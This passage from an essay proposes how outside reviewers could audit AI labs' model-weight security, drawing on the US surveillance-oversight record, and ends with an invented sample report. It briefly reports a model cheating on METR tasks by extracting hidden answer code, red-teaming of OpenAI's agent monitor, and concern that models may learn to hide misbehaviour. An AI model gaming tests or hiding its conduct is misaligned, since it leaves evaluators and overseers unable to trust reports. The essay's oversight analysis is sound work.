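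Because its members could read the files on each case, the Board was able to determine that the phone records had foiled no plots. The members also signed their report, so readers knew who was responsible if it was wrong. A review of how well a lab protects its model weights would need reviewers who have experience attacking and defending networks and the right to see whatever they ask for.

METR lacked that right in its first project at Anthropic. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and read internal data. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A similar refusal would matter more in a security review, because the company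 knows best which system it doesn't want tested.

METR could at least disclose the dropped check. Transluce has gone further and will publish a list of its requests to OpenAI and which ones OpenAI declined. Others could easily do the same, and such a list would have been useful in the Board's reports.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to Anthropic's employees, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The ties are real, and METR has disclosed them. During the project, one member of its team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Gyges is also right that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, though the same could be said of the Board, since the President turned out to be able to fire its members. A legal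 duty to admit auditors, as in Illinois, answers his criticism better than METR's good conduct does.

A reviewer who understands all of a company's defenses is a valuable target for spies, a security risk that Gyges does not raise. METR (2026) reported two attacks on its own systems in the first half of the year. In March somebody stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses.

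The usual remedy is to require reviewers to work on the company's premises and devices, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do. Reviewers of weight security would not need the weights themselves, only a way to test the protections around them. However, a company that owns the laptops may be able to see what its reviewers are looking into. I think this drawback is acceptable for the most sensitive material, provided the reviewers write up their conclusions somewhere else.

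### Dissents

Elisebeth Cook's 2014 dissent showed readers that the phone-records program could look vast or tiny, depending on what they counted. The Board's 2026 report came from only one member, so readers had to rely on senators for a second view.

AI evaluators have begun to disagree with companies in public. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. When METR (2026) changed its review of an earlier Anthropic report, it published both versions, with an appendix on the differences.

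These are disagreements between a reviewer and a company. A dissent also requires a second reviewer who has seen the same evidence and may publish a separate opinion under the same redaction rules. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, came close to writing a dissent in November. She wrote on her own website that, in her own reading of METR's report, Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research.

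Readers could see what the reviewers disagreed about, and they could put more trust in a unanimous finding if they knew that nobody had been obliged to sign it. Most readers would not know enough about network security to tell who was right, though. A company could also quote whichever reviewer it liked better, as both sides in Congress quoted the parts of the Board's reports that suited them. Readers would benefit only if the company did not choose all the reviewers. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable, but a company should not be able to reject someone for being difficult.

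### Testing the success stories

Officials claimed twelve successes for the phone records, and the Board asked whether investigators could have achieved each one without the records. An AI company's comparable successes would be attacks it had blocked. Reviewers could ask how skilled the attackers were, which layer of defense stopped them, and whether the next layer would have stopped them if that one had failed.

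This would expose exaggeration, but a company can list only the attacks it noticed. The reviewers could fill part of this gap by hiring people to try to copy a dummy file placed behind the same defenses as the weights. The reviewers would know how many attempts were made, so they could report what share the company noticed. Outsiders need some idea of that rate to interpret a company's statement that it has detected no thefts.

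In a similar exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and found several. Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI said it had patched those that affected systems in use, but that METR had not verified this. The exercise dealt with misbehaving AI agents rather than foreign spies, but it shows that a company will sometimes let outsiders attack its defenses and publish the result.

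Staged thefts are much better at disproving a claim of strong security than at proving one. A company that fails to stop hired testers has little hope of stopping a state. But one that stops them all might still lose its model weights to a state, because testers can't threaten an engineer's family or spend three years winning a supplier's trust.

### Findings with reasons

When Judge John Bates estimated how many domestic messages the NSA was collecting, he showed his calculation, so readers could see how much it relied on assumptions. AI evaluators can show their assumptions too. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts,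 and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR reported all three figures and warned that none was a robust measurement.

A judge also has a law to apply, and reviewers of weight security would need a standard specific enough that a company could fail it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' safety claims are mostly too high-level to verify or disprove. She was writing about the risk of losing control of AI, but Anthropic's hope of staying "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" is also too high-level to check. RAND's security levels are more useful because each is defined by the attackers a company should stop, although the experts disagreed about which measures would stop them.

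If reviewers start publishing adverse findings, companies may respond by promising less. SB 53 gives them a reason to, because it penalizes false statements about a framework but not a weak framework. Reviewers could counter this by applying an outside scale, such as RAND's, regardless of what a company promised. They could also publish a finding that a promise was too vague to test, which would embarrass companies enough to discourage some of the vagueness.

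Cotra would probably put less weight on verdicts. She wants third parties to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and tell good evaluators from friendly ones. This is right for the risk she has in mind, where the science is young and competitors could learn from each other's methods. But in security, detailed evidence about a weakness can help a thief, so the public will have to rely more on the reviewers' reasoning. That makes it more important for several reviewers to have seen the evidence.

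### A date for publication

Congress gave officials 180 days to review a surveillance court opinion for release, and in 2026 they missed the deadline and faced no consequences. A ruling stays secret until the executive branch acts. Under METR's agreement with Anthropic, by contrast, METR holds the report and can publish it unless Anthropic removes something. METR's team finished work at Anthropic on October 29 and published on November 5. For a security review, I would prioritize publication by default over any particular deadline.

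A fixed publication date could force reviewers to describe a security flaw that the company has not yet fixed. Software researchers face the same problem, and they commonly tell the manufacturer about a flaw privately and allow about ninety days for a fix before publishing the details. Reviewers could likewise publish their overall conclusions on time and note that they are withholding one finding until a certain date. If the company had not fixed the flaw by then, they could say so without explaining how the flaw works.

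OpenAI's right to ask its assessors for a delay could serve the same purpose. If the delay had no limit, however, the company could keep a bad report out of the news until its next model was on sale.

### Counts that keep their meaning

ODNI's yearly figures were most useful where the definitions stayed the same, or where the FBI recalculated earlier years after changing its method. But they did not include the FBI's filter searches, because the FBI had not considered them searches.

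Someone other than the AI company should therefore write the definitions. The choice of what to count matters even more. A company can reduce its number of security alerts by looking for fewer threats, so a better measure is the number of people who can copy the full weights without anyone else's help, which looking for fewer threats would not change. Other reasonable measures are the share of staged thefts that succeed and the number of serious flaws still open after ninety days.

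Managers will try to improve any number the public watches, sometimes at the expense of things nobody counts. For instance, they might shorten the list of people with access by making engineers share an account. Reviewers who could inspect the systems would have a fair chance of catching this, so a yearly series of figures needs such reviewers.

A different weakness of California's yearly summary is that it will combine incidents from all developers without naming them, so readers will not be able to tell a careful company from a careless one. The argument for leaving out names is that a ranking of AI labs by security might show thieves where to start. The government made a similar argument for having internet companies report surveillance orders in broad ranges. But a capable state can probably find the weakest lab by probing them all, which customers and lawmakers cannot do.

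### Admitted failures

The surveillance court's opinions were persuasive mainly because they described violations that the agencies had reported themselves. METR reasoned similarly about GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved, and this reassured METR about the company's ability to catch worse behavior. METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer problems, since those models might have learned to hide them.

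Reports of security failures should be read the same way. A company that reports thirty breaches of its access rules is at least looking for them, which may not be true of a company that reports none. But the company that looks hardest will also get the worst press coverage, as the FBI did over its searches for information about Americans. If disclosure stays voluntary, rival companies will have a good reason not to look.

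The remedy is to require every large developer to make the same disclosures and to report who discovered each failure. In the April 2026 case at Anthropic, an outsider's tip revealed that contractors had been misusing its models for weeks. The company handled the problem quickly, but learning of it from an outsider was a worse sign than finding it through its own monitoring would have been. Contractors are well placed to notice such failures, yet California's lawmakers removed them from SB 53's whistleblower protections before passing the bill.

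### Redactions that readers can weigh

The surveillance court's 2025 opinion has three nearly blank pages, and readers can't tell how much of the judge's reasoning is missing. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR's pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives readers more information about its redactions. METR's agreements let it say that, apart from the exceptions it marked, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

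According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR still published its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and a table showing which evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers cannot check the conclusion properly, but they can see that much of the best evidence for it is hidden.

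In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but thought the report was worthwhile despite them. In a review of weight security, companies would have a stronger reason to redact than wanting to stay ahead of competitors. They might have to remove nearly all of the detailed evidence, but the verdicts, counts and dissents could remain. These would be more useful if someone independent had read the full version.

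Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee oversees the company but belongs to the same organization. Mowshowitz prefers Congress and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. The surveillance record somewhat supports this idea. Ron Wyden was able to warn other senators about the court's secret ruling of March 2026 because he had read it.

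All of these rights depend on the contract. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information. METR said it had changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The later agreements improve on this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the deal.

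### Illustration: a two-page report on an invented lab

In the following example report, Larkfield AI, its reviewers and all the figures are invented. SL2 and SL3 are RAND's security levels for stopping professional hackers and criminal syndicates, respectively.

> **Security of model weights at Larkfield AI, 2027**
>
> By Ruiz, Okafor and Hale, appointed by the state
>
> Larkfield says that it meets SL3. It does not claim that it could stop a state, and we found no reason to think it could.
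>
> **Finding 1 (Ruiz and Okafor).** Larkfield met SL3 in December, but from January to August it kept a full copy of its best model on a research cluster that met only SL2. It deleted the copy when we pointed this out.
>
> **Finding 2 (unanimous).** We hired testers to steal a dummy file that Larkfield guarded the same way as its weights. They succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts, and Larkfield noticed 2 of the 5 thefts.
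>
> **Finding 3 (unanimous).** Larkfield broke its own access rules 31 times. In 19 cases, a faulty software update had left a former contractor's account open. Larkfield discovered 27 of the breaches, and outsiders reported the other 4.
>
> **Dissent from Finding 1 (Hale).** Larkfield left a full copy poorly protected for eight months, and a thief needs only one. Its logs for that cluster go back only sixty days. I would not say that it met SL3 in 2027.
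>
> **Redactions.** Larkfield removed two passages. One describes an unfixed flaw that the testers used, and Finding 2 depends on it. On June 1 we will either publish that passage or report that the flaw is still open. The other names a supplier and affects no finding. A committee of the state legislature has the full text.
>
> **Not examined.** Larkfield would not show us its file on an engineer it dismissed in May. We do not know whether the case involved the weights.

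The second page would carry the yearly counts:

| Count | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| People who can copy the full weights alone | 41 | 12 |
| Staged thefts attempted | 16 | 20 |
| Staged thefts that succeeded | 7 | 5 |
| Successful staged thefts that Larkfield noticed | 1 | 2 |
| Serious flaws open for more than 90 days | 6 | 9 |
| Breaches of access rules | 23 | 31 |

A reader without technical training could conclude that Larkfield's claim was true in December and misleading about the rest of the year. The reviewers agree on the facts about the research cluster, but Hale disagrees with the other two about whether to judge the company on its best month or its worst. A reader can form an opinion on that without knowing where the cluster is.

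The fall from 41 people to 12 is the best news in the report, because the reviewers could check it against the company's access records. One bad update caused most of the breaches, and Larkfield found nearly all of them itself, so the rise in breaches is less alarming than it looks. I would worry more about the nine old flaws, which Larkfield knew about and had not fixed.

The success rate of the staged thefts fell from 44 percent the year before to 25 percent, but with so few attempts, luck could explain the difference. Larkfield noticed two of the five successful thefts, or 40 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 5 and 85 percent. Suppose a reader had started with a 20 percent suspicion that a state stole the weights that year, the same invented figure as in the earlier example. If Larkfield notices 40 percent of successful thefts, its statement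 that it had detected none should reduce the suspicion to 13 percent. Across the plausible range of detection rates, the remaining suspicion would be between 4 and 19 percent. These figures don't account for the fact that a state would be better at hiding than the hired testers.

A foreign spy reading the same two pages would learn that Larkfield is vulnerable to theft, which the spy probably assumed already, and that it has an unfixed flaw somewhere. The copy on the research cluster is gone. Nobody can say whether someone took it before September, because the logs that might have shown this no longer exist.
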